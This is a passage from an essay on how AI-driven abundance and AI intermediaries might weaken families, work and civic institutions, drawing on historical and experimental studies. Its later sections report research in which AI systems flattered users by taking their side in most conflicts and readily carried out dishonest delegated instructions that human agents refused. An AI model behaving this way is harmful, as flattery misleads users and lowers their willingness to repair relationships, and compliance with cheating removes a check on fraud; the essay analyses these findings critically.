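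But people can tell an interviewer that democracy is good without giving anything up for it. Valgarðsson also cites evidence that distrustful people are more likely to vote for aspiring autocrats. He suggests they may not see these politicians as autocrats, may consider the other candidates just as undemocratic, or may care more about their own grievances. He thinks distrust probably contributes to the decline of democracies, although he is still analyzing this. If he is right, most people could go on valuing democracy while doing too little to protect it.

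Political trust is also a poor guide to how people treat each other. The share of Americans who said in surveys that most people can be trusted did fall, from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. But the *World Happiness Report* of 2025 found that people around the world gave to charity, volunteered and helped strangers about 10% more often in 2024 than before the pandemic. People may trust each other less than before and still be as willing to help.

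### How quickly values fade

How fast values fade seems to depend on who is still passing them on. Conduct can change within hours, as it did in Montreal, but none of these cases shows people losing a value that quickly. East German adults changed some of their views in about the first decade and then mostly kept the rest. The differences along the Habsburg border and between the Kuba and the Lele lasted about a century, though it is uncertain whether either is a difference in values.

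In each case, something that could pass on the old attitudes was still working. After 1990, East German children went to reformed schools in a different political system, but their parents still raised them. Of these cases, this comes closest to testing what families can do without state support. Families passed on part of the difference in attitudes to the next generation, but only on some questions.

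The Habsburg case suggests that families are not always needed. Wars and expulsions moved so many people in and out of the region that the researchers doubt parents alone preserved the difference. They suggest that schools, the quality of local officials and people's repeated dealings with one another also helped. A newcomer who finds that the local police don't ask for bribes soon stops offering them. This can happen only where people still have to deal with the police.

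The Kuba study is a warning that parents can also pass on less of a value than their own parents did. If parents teach a value less when an institution makes it seem unnecessary, they may not start again when the institution weakens. The Ik case is more encouraging, because their norms recovered, or survived, even though the famine killed children and old people. Enough of the surviving adults remembered how the Ik were supposed to treat one another.

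Values would therefore probably change slowly in a society that loses one institution while its families, schools and neighbourhoods continue to function. Step 4 of the argument describes a different situation, in which people lose an institution and also stop relying on teachers, neighbours and relatives for much of what children now learn from them. None of these historical cases shows what would happen then.

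Any effect on values could also take a long time to detect. The first Germans born after reunification turned 18 in 2008, and researchers couldn't compare a reasonable number of them until 2017. If AI changed several institutions within a decade, children growing up after the first change would still be too young to survey when the last one happened.

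## What abundance does to the need for institutions

The East Germans, the Ik and the people of New Orleans all lost institutions while they still needed one another to get by. Advanced AI could instead remove that need. Under abundance, AI would supply goods and services so cheaply that most people would need neither wages nor mutual help to live. They could then manage without paid work, marriage or the parish, even though nobody had abolished them.

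People often keep up a practice partly because they need what comes with it. A job pays the rent, a spouse brings a second income and care in illness, a neighbour lends a ladder, and a congregation helps members who have fallen on hard times. These needs give people a reason to take part even when they would rather not. Hodgson and Gehlen hold that regular participation then produces habits and attachments. If the need disappears, those who care least can stay away, and the others have fewer people to do things with. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (2026) adds that when AI lets people do a great deal alone, they give up more by working together, because they have to wait for others.

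Two studies suggest that people use congregations partly as insurance. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Daniel Hungerman estimated in 2007 that American churches cut their charitable spending by about 30% in response to the New Deal's relief programmes in the 1930s. Daniel Chen (2010) found that Indonesian families hit hard by the financial crisis of 1997–98 took up more Koran study, but the increase was much smaller in places where they could borrow money. Neither study shows that believers lose their faith once they have other insurance.

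### Durkheim on sudden wealth

The classic argument that prosperity can be dangerous comes from Durkheim's *Suicide* (1897). He thought that nothing in the human body or mind limits how much comfort a person can want. An animal stops when it has eaten enough, but a human being can always imagine something better, so the limit has to come from society. People in any period have a rough idea of how well a labourer, a clerk or an official may reasonably hope to live, and those who accept it are fairly content.

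Sudden wealth upsets these expectations, and new ones take time to form. In the meantime people don't know how much it is reasonable to hope for, so they want more than they can get, and each gain disappoints them. Sudden loss is also painful because people have to want less than they are used to wanting. Durkheim called the lack of limits in both cases anomie.

His evidence was suicide statistics. Vienna had 153 suicides in 1873 and 216 in 1874, at the height of a financial crisis. If poverty explained this increase, he reasoned, suicides should fall in good times, but he found that they rose then too. In Italy the suicide rate increased by 36% between 1871 and 1877, after unification stimulated trade and industry. In Prussia the number of suicides increased by 90% between 1875 and 1886, after victory over France brought in an enormous indemnity. In Paris 567 people killed themselves during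 the seven months of the 1889 exposition, against 517 in the same months of the previous year.

The figures for slumps are more convincing than those for booms. Most of Durkheim's evidence of Italian growth, such as the tripling of steam power, dates from 1876 or later, but suicides rose faster before 1877 than after. The increase in Prussia followed the crash of 1873, which he blamed for the suicides in Vienna, so it may have been a response to loss. Expositions also attract visitors, and some of the suicides may have been among them.

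Feijun Luo and colleagues (2011), however, found that American suicide rates from 1928 to 2007 generally rose in recessions and fell in expansions. The rate rose from 18.0 per 100,000 people in 1928 to 22.1 in 1932, during the Great Depression. Durkheim was probably right that sudden loss can drive people to suicide, but he did not establish that sudden gain does the same. He also inferred from the suicides that people's wants were boundless, without measuring those wants.

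Durkheim gave two explanations for why prosperity can do harm, and they have different implications for AI. One is that the harm comes from abrupt change, in which case it should pass once people have settled on new expectations, and slower change would do less of it. The other is that wealth itself is harmful, in which case the harm would last as long as the wealth. He wrote that poverty protects people because it is "a restraint in itself", and cited as evidence that French departments with more people of independent means had more suicides. But those departments may have differed in other ways, such as having larger towns. He added that the danger was no reason to stop improving people's material condition.

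### A village without work

The best-known study of people without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village where almost everyone had depended on one textile factory. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, described the village three years after the factory closed. His colleagues Marie Jahoda and Hans Zeisel published the full results as a book shortly afterward. Only eighty of the roughly 1,500 inhabitants still had work. According to Beaumont (1934), 367 of the 478 families depended entirely on the dole. The researchers handed out clothes and ran a sewing class to get to know people and be of some use. They collected records on all the families and, as Migrant Knowledge (2020) notes, time sheets from eighty individuals.

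Most of the villagers came to want less, though on Durkheim's theory they should have gone on wanting what they could no longer have. The village's children asked for Christmas presents worth 1.5 schillings on average, while classmates from villages with less unemployment asked for 4 schillings' worth. Lazarsfeld called this attitude resignation. He thought it protected people up to a point, but that they would break down if their incomes kept falling.

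People in Marienthal also lost interest in things that cost nothing. Loans from the free library fell by half. Villagers stopped reading even free newspapers and left political organisations that had stopped charging them dues. They became unpunctual and could not say how they had spent their time. Losing one institution therefore seems to have weakened several others. Clavey (2019) places the study within a Marxist debate about the future of the working class. Socialist researchers are unlikely to have hoped to find workers giving up politics, which makes that result more credible.

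But the villagers had lost their incomes as well as their work. They lived on about one schilling a day, and half of their suppers were coffee and a little bread. Those Lazarsfeld classed as unbroken had 34 schillings a month on average, the resigned had 30 and the broken had 23. Hunger and worry may explain much of the apathy.

Jahoda later argued that a job gives people more than money, including a timetable, contacts outside the family, a shared purpose and a place in society. If she was right, full pay for the unemployed would not have been enough to save Marienthal's clubs and library. But part of the harm may have a different cause. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although their days had hardly changed. This is probably because nobody expects a pensioner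 to have a job. Some of the misery of unemployment would then come from breaking a norm, and that part could fade in a society where people no longer expected each other to work.

### Money without work

Unlike the Marienthal villagers, lottery winners gain money and can keep their jobs. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared Swedish players who had the same chance of a large prize but won different amounts. For each million kronor won (about $140,000), unmarried men were 4.7 percentage points more likely to marry within five years, an increase of about 30%.

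Among women who were already married, by contrast, the same sum nearly doubled the risk of divorce within two years but made no clear difference over ten. Cesarini and colleagues suggest that the money may have hastened the end of marriages that were already failing. The risk rose only among women with low incomes, who presumably had relied most on their husbands' earnings. Among women with high incomes, it fell in the long run.

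American results are partly similar. Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2023), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Homeownership, Marriage, and Fertility*, used tax records to follow people who won a state lottery between the ages of 25 and 44. Each $100,000 won made single winners of both sexes about 2.7 percentage points more likely to be married a year later, and roughly half the effect remained after five years. The money did not make existing marriages last longer. If anything, it increased divorce in states where courts do not have to split a prize equally.

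Need therefore seems to hold some marriages together, at least for a while, but lack of money also keeps people from marrying. An account of abundance that includes only the first effect would predict too much divorce. Most marriages survived a large prize, which is consistent with Gehlen's view that several reasons support a marriage at once.

Lottery winners work less. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) estimates that each extra dollar of unearned income reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents, and by more in richer households. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues) finds a smaller response in Sweden, where winners' earnings fell only modestly, though the drop began at once and lasted.

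Lottery studies based on tax and population records contain little about what winners care about, but researchers in a large American experiment asked participants about this. For three years, two non-profit organisations gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes and $50 a month to 2,000 others, assigned at random. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the larger payments, about 40% of household income, reduced the share of recipients in the labour market by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by about as much. Marriage and divorce rates did not change significantly.

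Other trials have found less effect on work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, calculates that the share of people with jobs rose by 0.8 percentage points on average across 30 randomised pilots. Only four of these gave money to 500 people or more, so the average is weak evidence about large programmes.

The recipients of $1,000 a month mostly kept their values. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no change in their trust in government, support for democracy or political participation. There was some evidence that they came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society. One would expect the opposite if people valued work only because they needed the wages. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* connects the overall stability with earlier research in which many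 political beliefs form early in life and persist.

The recipients' sense of well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group. Durkheim might have seen this as a case of wants growing as soon as they are satisfied. But people commonly get used to both good and bad events, and these recipients also knew the payments would end.

### Children who grow up with more money

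If values form early, it makes more sense to study children than adults. The best evidence on children comes from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina, who opened a casino on their reservation in the 1990s and began to pay part of the profits to every adult member. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?*, could study the effect because researchers were already interviewing 1,420 local children, 350 of them American Indian. The payments raised Cherokee household income by an average of about $3,500 a year, or 15%.

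Akee and colleagues compared younger Cherokee children, whose families received the money while they were still at home, with older ones who had mostly grown up before it came. They also compared both groups with non-Indian neighbours of the same ages. The payments raised conscientiousness (being responsible and hardworking) by 21% of a standard deviation and agreeableness (being cooperative and unselfish) by 27%. These changes would move an average child to about the 58th percentile in conscientiousness and the 61st in agreeableness. The children who had started with the lowest scores gained the most.

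So the money did not make these children idle or selfish, contrary to what a simple reading of Durkheim might suggest. Their parents worked as much as before and were no more likely to divorce. They also got on better with each other, argued less with their children and supervised them more closely. The trait scores came from parents, who may have rated their children more kindly once they had less to worry about. The effect on conscientiousness was also less certain when the researchers looked only at changes within the same child.

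Some effects lasted. *Child Mental Health, Family Circumstance, and Long-Term Success* (Akee, Copeland and Simeonova, 2024) found fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety at age 30. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents in the three-year American experiment who received $1,000 a month spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely. In both cases the money probably helped by strengthening an institution, the family, while parents still had work to go to.

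### Why these studies stop short of abundance

None of these studies examines a whole society without work. Golosov and colleagues stress that a lottery win changes one household's wealth while wages, prices and other people's circumstances stay the same. The winner's neighbours still go to work, and his children attend a school that prepares them for jobs. A single man who wins may be more attractive to potential wives because he is now richer than other men, an advantage that would vanish if all men became rich together.

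The payments were also too small or too short-lived. Few people could live on $1,000 a month, and recipients knew when it would stop. The Cherokee payments seemed permanent but covered only part of a family's needs. Even the winners of the largest lottery prizes still spent their money on goods and services from other people. Under abundance, machines would provide many of these, so neither rich nor poor people would need a human nurse.

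Norms may also collapse suddenly once enough people abandon them, as the custom in Granovetter's imaginary village did, and small studies cannot detect this. The expectation that adults have jobs would survive if one family in a thousand stopped working, but nobody knows what would happen to it if half of them did.

The citizens of small oil states such as Kuwait and Qatar may be the closest existing example of abundance. They became rich within a generation or two, and foreigners do most of the work there. Religion and family have remained strong, which shows that a society can become rich quickly without its values collapsing. But most employed citizens have government jobs, partly because their rulers chose to share the oil money that way, so these states don't show what happens when work ends.

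Popular writing on abundance often cites an experiment with mice. In 1968 the American researcher John Calhoun put four pairs of mice into an enclosure with unlimited food and water and no predators. The colony grew to about 2,200. Then the females stopped raising their young, many males withdrew from the others, and the colony eventually died out. This is weak evidence about people's need for institutions, because Calhoun was studying crowding and his mice could not leave. He also followed only one colony, and mice cannot agree on new rules when the old pattern fails.

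### Security and self-expression

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart expected prosperity to change values without destroying them. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he argued that people care most about what was scarce when they were young. People who grew up with hunger or war put order and a stable economy first, while those who grew up safe take survival for granted and care more about autonomy, self-expression and having a say in decisions.

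He tested this with surveys that began in six western European countries around 1970. People chose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Among those over 65, people who chose order and prices outnumbered those who chose the other pair by more than ten to one, while among the youngest adults the two groups were about equal. In later surveys the younger generation did not become more like its elders as it aged, which suggests that the difference came from upbringing.

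In *Religion's Sudden Decline* (2021), Inglehart reported that 43 of 49 countries had become less religious since about 2007. He argued that strict rules about marriage and childbearing make sense where many infants die, and that people abandon them as life becomes safer. The less religious countries tended to have less corruption and fewer murders than the more religious ones, though this comparison cannot show what caused the difference.

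Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that Inglehart's question about national goals included an answer for people worried about prices but none for people worried about jobs. When unemployment replaced inflation as the main economic problem in the 1980s, some people worried about jobs chose free speech or more say in government instead, so their values appeared to have changed. Inglehart's broader surveys depend less on this question because they ask about many other subjects.

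Inglehart's prediction has better support than Durkheim's, and it fits the weak version of the argument. A society of people who prize autonomy might have fewer lasting marriages and emptier churches, but its members would still hold values they could defend. Support for gay rights and women's equality, for example, grew in the same countries over the same period.

But the Europeans in his surveys were secure because of institutions. They had jobs, schools, unions and public pensions, and most had parents who worked. His findings show what happens when institutions meet people's needs reliably, which is close to what Gehlen meant by background fulfilment. People who depend on machines that others own may feel less secure, especially since states and firms that no longer need workers would have less reason to look after them.

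### Whether people have to learn how to be free

Even secure people need something to do. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week. He welcomed this but also dreaded it, because people had trained themselves for generations to strive and not to enjoy. Living standards have since risen about as much as he forecast, but working hours have fallen much less than he thought they would. One reason is that people found more things to want, as Durkheim would have expected. Growing wants may keep people in paid work for a long time, provided someone will still employ them. Adorno, who wanted production to serve people's needs rather than profit, would have seen an end to forced work as a gain.

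*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops Keynes's worry into an argument about institutions. It argues that free time alone will not enable most people to seriously take up the activities people often expect after automation, such as making art, caring for others, studying philosophy or playing games. They first need years of practice among people with high standards, usually when they are young. Pursued this way, these activities fit what the sociologist Robert Stebbins calls "serious leisure", free-time pursuits that demand skill and persistence.

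The essay's evidence includes a decline in reading in the United States. The share of adults who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 48.5% in 2022, and the share of 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day from 27% in 2012 to 14% in 2023. The essay also cites long-term research in which attitudes formed by late adolescence explain a third of the differences in adult reading forty years later.

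These figures describe people who still had jobs or schoolwork, so they do not show what people would do without those obligations. Other causes also account for the remaining two thirds of the differences. The cash experiment is more relevant. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients used their extra time mainly for leisure, and could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare or self-improvement. But recipients gained only an hour or two a week, which is too little to learn the violin or run a choir.

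Retirement is a longer test of what people do when they no longer need wages. In the University of the Third Age, which began in France in 1973, retired people study history, languages or music together, and in the British version they teach one another without pay. It has hundreds of thousands of members in Britain alone, so adults can evidently build new institutions for their free time. However, these members had been to school and had spent decades keeping appointments, and many other pensioners spend most of their free time watching television.

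The essay is therefore more persuasive about children than about adults. Someone who has learned to rehearse, finish a book or be on time can carry the habit into a life without work. A child whose parents no longer do any of these things would have to learn them elsewhere. The essay's examples, which include community choirs, sports leagues and volunteer fire departments, also show that an institution can demand a great deal of people without paying them. A choir relies on its singers to come to rehearsal, even though they could live without the income or support of a choir.

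### How far abundance has come

By late 2026 AI had changed the way many people worked but had freed very few from having to work. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, which Gallup published in November 2026, reported that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day. In December, Fortune cited Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses used AI. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, about 72% of people aged 15 to 64 had a job in 2025.

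So far, AI has mainly made advice, text, images and software cheap. People with low incomes spend much of their money on rent and food, and they still need wages or benefits to pay for both.

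## What happens when AI replaces the people between us and what we seek

Abundance would weaken institutions by removing needs. AI can also weaken them by giving people another way to meet the needs they still have. A student with a question used to need a teacher, and a tenant in dispute with a landlord needed a lawyer, but both could now ask an AI system instead. Economists speak of disintermediation when buyers bypass a middleman, as travellers did when they began booking flights without a travel agent. Here the word means using AI directly in place of the people and organizations that stood between a person and what they sought.

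This replacement is further along than abundance, because AI has already made advice easy to get. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talked to AI instead of people for "serious conversations", and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice.

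### A quarrel between a sister and a brother

Suppose the daughter who cooks for her father loses her temper with her brother when he cancels a visit for the third time. She tells him, in front of his children, that he is just waiting for the old man to die. He stops answering her calls. She thinks she was more or less right, but she can't sleep.

In many families she would take this to someone like an aunt, who might advise her to ring him on Sunday and not mention the inheritance. An AI system can do that too, and may do it better. It is available at midnight, has no favourites among the relatives, and can draw on far more family quarrels than the aunt has seen.

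But the aunt does several other things, mostly without meaning to. She knows the brother and may have heard his version, so she can correct the daughter and tell her that the remark was cruel. The AI system has only the daughter's account, which she can reword until she likes the reply. If the daughter promises the aunt that she will apologise, the aunt will ask about it at the next family lunch. Because the aunt gave up an afternoon, the daughter also owes her a serious attempt to follow the advice, and a hearing when the aunt has troubles of her own. And the daughter gets some practice in giving way, because she is sitting opposite someone who disagrees with her and cannot end the conversation by closing a chat window.

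The conversation also affects the aunt, who states the family's rule aloud when she tells her niece what a sister owes a brother. Children in the next room may hear it. If everyone consulted an AI in private, families could stop saying such rules aloud, even if each member received excellent advice.

Some of these losses would help people. The aunt may gossip, or believe that sisters should always give in to brothers. A woman whose husband hits her is better off without elders who press her to reconcile. Many people have no aunt to ask. A professional mediator avoids some of these faults, hears both sides and witnesses the agreement, but charges a fee and needs both parties to attend.

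An AI system could take over more than the advice if both siblings agreed to use the same one and let it keep a record of their promises. Obligation is the hardest part to replace, because people don't owe a machine their time. The rest depends largely on how developers build these systems and which ones people choose.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users or flatter them too much, can keep these systems from correcting people. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven AI systems on 11,587 queries. Of these, 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts where readers had voted against the writer. The AI systems still took the writer's side in 51% of these cases on average. Across all the queries, they endorsed what the user had done 49% more often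 than people did.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with an AI system that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a 10% reduction in willingness. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, and flattering replies reduced this willingness by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

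In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. These participants trusted it more, but flattery affected them as much as it affected the others. The damage therefore seems to come from the flattery itself, whoever supplies it.

The experiments had no comparison group that talked to a friend or to no one. So we can't tell whether flattery made people more stubborn than they already were or criticism made them more willing to apologise, and the results don't show that an AI adviser is worse than a friend or relative. The human answers in the first part of the study came largely from strangers online, who risk nothing by being blunt, while a relative might well take the person's side. The experiments also measured only what people intended and wrote straight after the replies, not what they later did.

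If the critical version moved people towards an apology, then AI can supply correction. But people liked it less. Participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return, so developers have a commercial reason to keep the flattery. They do sometimes remove it, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it praised everything. Milder flattery is harder to notice, though, and participants often described the flattering version as "objective" or "fair".

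Cheng told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills they need for difficult social situations. The Miami Herald (2026) quotes another researcher who thinks friction between people who are not perfectly attuned deepens relationships and develops moral understanding. Without that friction, the daughter would miss out on practice in giving way. The worry is reasonable, but a single conversation is too short to make anyone lose a skill.

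### Courts, universities and newspapers

Like an aunt in a family, judges, professors and editors correct people, keep records and hold others to what they said. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI will ruin the institutions these people work in. They define an institution as the norms and values that people share across a whole field, such as medicine.

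This definition counts values as part of an institution, so an institution's decline would affect values by definition, and step 3 of the argument would need no evidence. The argument is more useful as a claim about practices, because that leaves open what happens to values once the practices stop.

In Hartzog and Silbey's account, a healthy institution has a purpose, a hierarchy of roles, experts, and enough independence to correct itself. It can also adapt. The March of Dimes, an American charity set up to fight polio, turned to birth defects and premature birth after the polio vaccine succeeded. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages this ability even when people use AI as its designers intended. They attribute the damage to AI's "affordances", the actions that a thing's design encourages, such as lifting a mug.

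AI begins to damage expertise when people hand tasks to a system that seems reliable. Employees lose practice and have less know-how to pass on to their successors if the system does the work well, and somebody else has to find and fix the mistakes if it doesn't. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of people who had received careless AI-generated work from a colleague, in which 54% came to see the colleague as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy.

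Much of their evidence for the loss of skill comes from office workers' reports about themselves. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide a better test. They examined the records of experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help them spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, these doctors found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The two groups of patients were not randomly assigned and may have differed, but the drop is what one would expect if the doctors had come to rely on AI.

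According to Hartzog and Silbey, AI hides choices that somebody has made. When an insurer uses an AI filter to reject medical bills, the patient learns that she has to pay but not why. The developers have in effect set the rule, and neither she nor the insurer's staff can argue with it. Automation also removes people who might refuse to cooperate. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders by not passing on a warning of American missiles that he judged to be a false alarm. A whistleblower similarly risks her job. Hartzog and Silbey argue that an AI system has nothing to lose, so its objections would carry no weight.

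The claim about human ties draws on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who thought societies depend on generalised reciprocity, in which people do favours without expecting anything back from the recipient, because they are confident that somebody will help them in turn. An AI system cannot pass a favour on, and it takes up time that people could have spent with one another. Someone who sends an AI agent to do the shopping also no longer chats with the grocer.

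Hartzog and Silbey imagine a person who gets a $100,000 tax bill because of an AI system that the tax office cannot explain. Even if the sum is correct, she cannot check the reasons for it, predict how the system would treat someone else, or properly contest the bill. They also doubt that a calculation can settle whether a defendant "takes responsibility", which a judge has to work out from the story of the case.

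University teaching and research depend on experts judging one another's work, and Hartzog and Silbey fear that students who leave the hard parts of their work to AI will never learn to judge. They also cite a school survey in which half of the students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers. In journalism, they worry more about a loss of courage than about errors. A reporter has to decide which question to ask, put it to someone powerful, and tell readers things they would prefer not to hear. Readers who get used to agreeable machine-written text may lose patience with such reporting.

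Safeguards might prevent some of this. Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson that officials should use AI only where particular people remain accountable and staff can check that the system works. They reply that such rules soon fail when people are under pressure to save time and money. If so, much of the harm comes from that pressure and not from the design of AI, which was supposed to be the cause.

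Their footnotes also contain a counterexample, which shows that an institution can notice it is becoming dependent and respond. When companies offered law schools cheap access to legal databases on the condition that the schools train students to use them, universities built free databases instead.

Hartzog and Silbey's remedies are much milder than their diagnosis. They call for political reform, local action and bans on a few practices, such as facial recognition surveillance. *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) discusses this mismatch and the case for AI tools made for a particular institution. If such tools can work, the harm depends on which AI an institution adopts and how, which is a weaker claim than the one in the original essay's title.

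### Perlman's question and Horwitz's review

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In the abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he argues that they compare AI with courts that give reasons, universities that inquire freely and newspapers that hold the powerful to account. Real institutions often fall short of this, he says, and AI might make some of their failings less serious. He expects the future to be messier than either a "death sentence" or a utopia.

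The law professor Paul Horwitz reviewed both papers for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, and quotes Perlman's best example. Without imperfect help from AI, someone who cannot afford a lawyer would usually get no help at all. Perlman therefore wants people to judge each use of AI separately, weighing its benefits against its harm to the institution. Horwitz notes that Suffolk is enthusiastic about AI and that Perlman, by his own account, used Claude to draft much of the text, but neither fact makes the question a bad one.

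Perlman is right that a comparison with ideal institutions proves little, but his own comparison is incomplete because it considers one person at a time. A daughter with no aunt gains from an AI adviser and harms nobody, but a daughter who has an aunt may find the machine easier and stop visiting. If enough relatives do the same, each perhaps for sensible reasons, the family stops turning to the aunt for advice. A cousin who would have preferred her then finds that the aunt has lost touch with everybody's affairs. A full answer to Perlman's question would have to consider both what a person would otherwise have had and what everybody would have after many people had made the same choice. Hartzog and Silbey have no data on either.

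Horwitz thinks the question is somewhat beside the point. He values the essay for treating institutions as social practices and not judging them only by what they produce. He compares Perlman's approach to ordinary cost-benefit analysis and Hartzog and Silbey's to the precautionary principle, under which a risk of catastrophic and irreversible harm justifies acting before the evidence is complete. The comparison describes the disagreement well, but it doesn't settle whether the harm would be irreversible. Some past losses were permanent, such as Hawaii's taboos, but generosity apparently returned among the Ik.

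Horwitz's own objection is that people were abandoning institutional roles before AI arrived. In 2020, reporters at the *New York Times* protested about the opinion section, over which they had no authority, and its editor, James Bennet, lost his job. Horwitz thinks the publisher failed to defend the separation between news and opinion. Others might see staff holding an editor to account, and one newsroom is not much evidence. Surveys do support him on the timing, since trust in parliaments had been falling for three decades by 2019. He suggests that AI may be speeding up a decline that had already begun. If so, researchers who find that an institution declined after adopting AI will also have to show that it declined faster than before.

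### Agents who can refuse

The claim that human intermediaries act as a check is easier to test than most of Hartzog and Silbey's argument. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. In the basic task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, earning more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves.

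Other participants had a machine report for them. About three quarters told it to be honest when they had to give it explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a two. Only 12 to 16% chose full honesty when they instead set a dial between accuracy and profit. Apparently, people who would not write down a lie or explicitly instruct a machine to lie were willing to ask it for profit and let it decide what to report.

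The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or an AI model. People did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But human agents often refused to carry out fully dishonest instructions, even though obeying would have paid them more, while the AI models usually complied. Adding a warning to the models' instructions reduced cheating but seldom stopped it completely.

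An accountant who refuses to falsify a return makes tax fraud slightly harder, and a client who replaces her with an obedient machine removes that obstacle. This gives some experimental support to Hartzog and Silbey's point about Petrov. It also suggests that developers can help by training models to refuse and by designing controls that make people say what they want done.

The experiments provide less evidence about what participants valued. A person who reports her own roll honestly and then turns a dial towards profit has probably not changed her mind about lying. She has found a way to gain from a lie without quite telling it herself. To learn whether delegating changes people's values, researchers would have to let them delegate for months and then check whether they still reported their own rolls honestly.

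### Company from a machine

Besides advice and services, people seek company from AI. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so some of the improvement probably came from taking part in the study. But on most days, the chatbot users were less lonely than the control group.

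A longer trial gave a less cheerful result. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, exchanging more than 300,000 messages. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, and whether they discussed personal matters. None of the assigned conditions significantly affected loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others.

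The chatbot may have caused this, or people whose social lives were already getting worse may have turned to it more. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot and everyone used it to some extent.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 participants spent ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games without AI. Using Replika had no significant overall effect on participants' social health or relationships. Within the Replika group, people who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends.

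These trials do not support the claim that AI companions generally isolate people, at least not within a month. But ten minutes a day is very little. Someone who spends three hours every evening with a chatbot gives up time she might have spent with friends, and no trial could ethically assign people to do that for years.

### AI between people who disagree

AI can also stand between people without replacing either of them. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control for online conversations. In some pairs, an AI model suggested ways for one person to phrase a message more politely or show that they had understood the other side. That person could use or ignore the suggestions. Their partners found the conversation better and became more willing to respect people with opposing views. Participants' positions on guns did not change noticeably.

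Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) went further with the Habermas Machine, a system named after Gehlen's critic. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. The system drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group could accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms as well as the majority's view.

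Both results count against Hartzog and Silbey's claim that the basic features of AI isolate people. But the two systems differ in how much practice they give people in giving way. Argyle's participants still had to answer an opponent in their own name. Tessler's participants wrote to the machine, not to each other, so they could reach agreement without anyone conceding a point directly to another person. If the daughter and her brother used a system like Tessler's, they might quickly agree on a rota for visiting their father and still not be speaking to each other.

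### From conduct to lasting values

A short exchange with an AI system can have effects that outlast it. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. But these were beliefs about what had happened, which the model changed by offering evidence, and evidence is less help in deciding whether a sister should apologise first.

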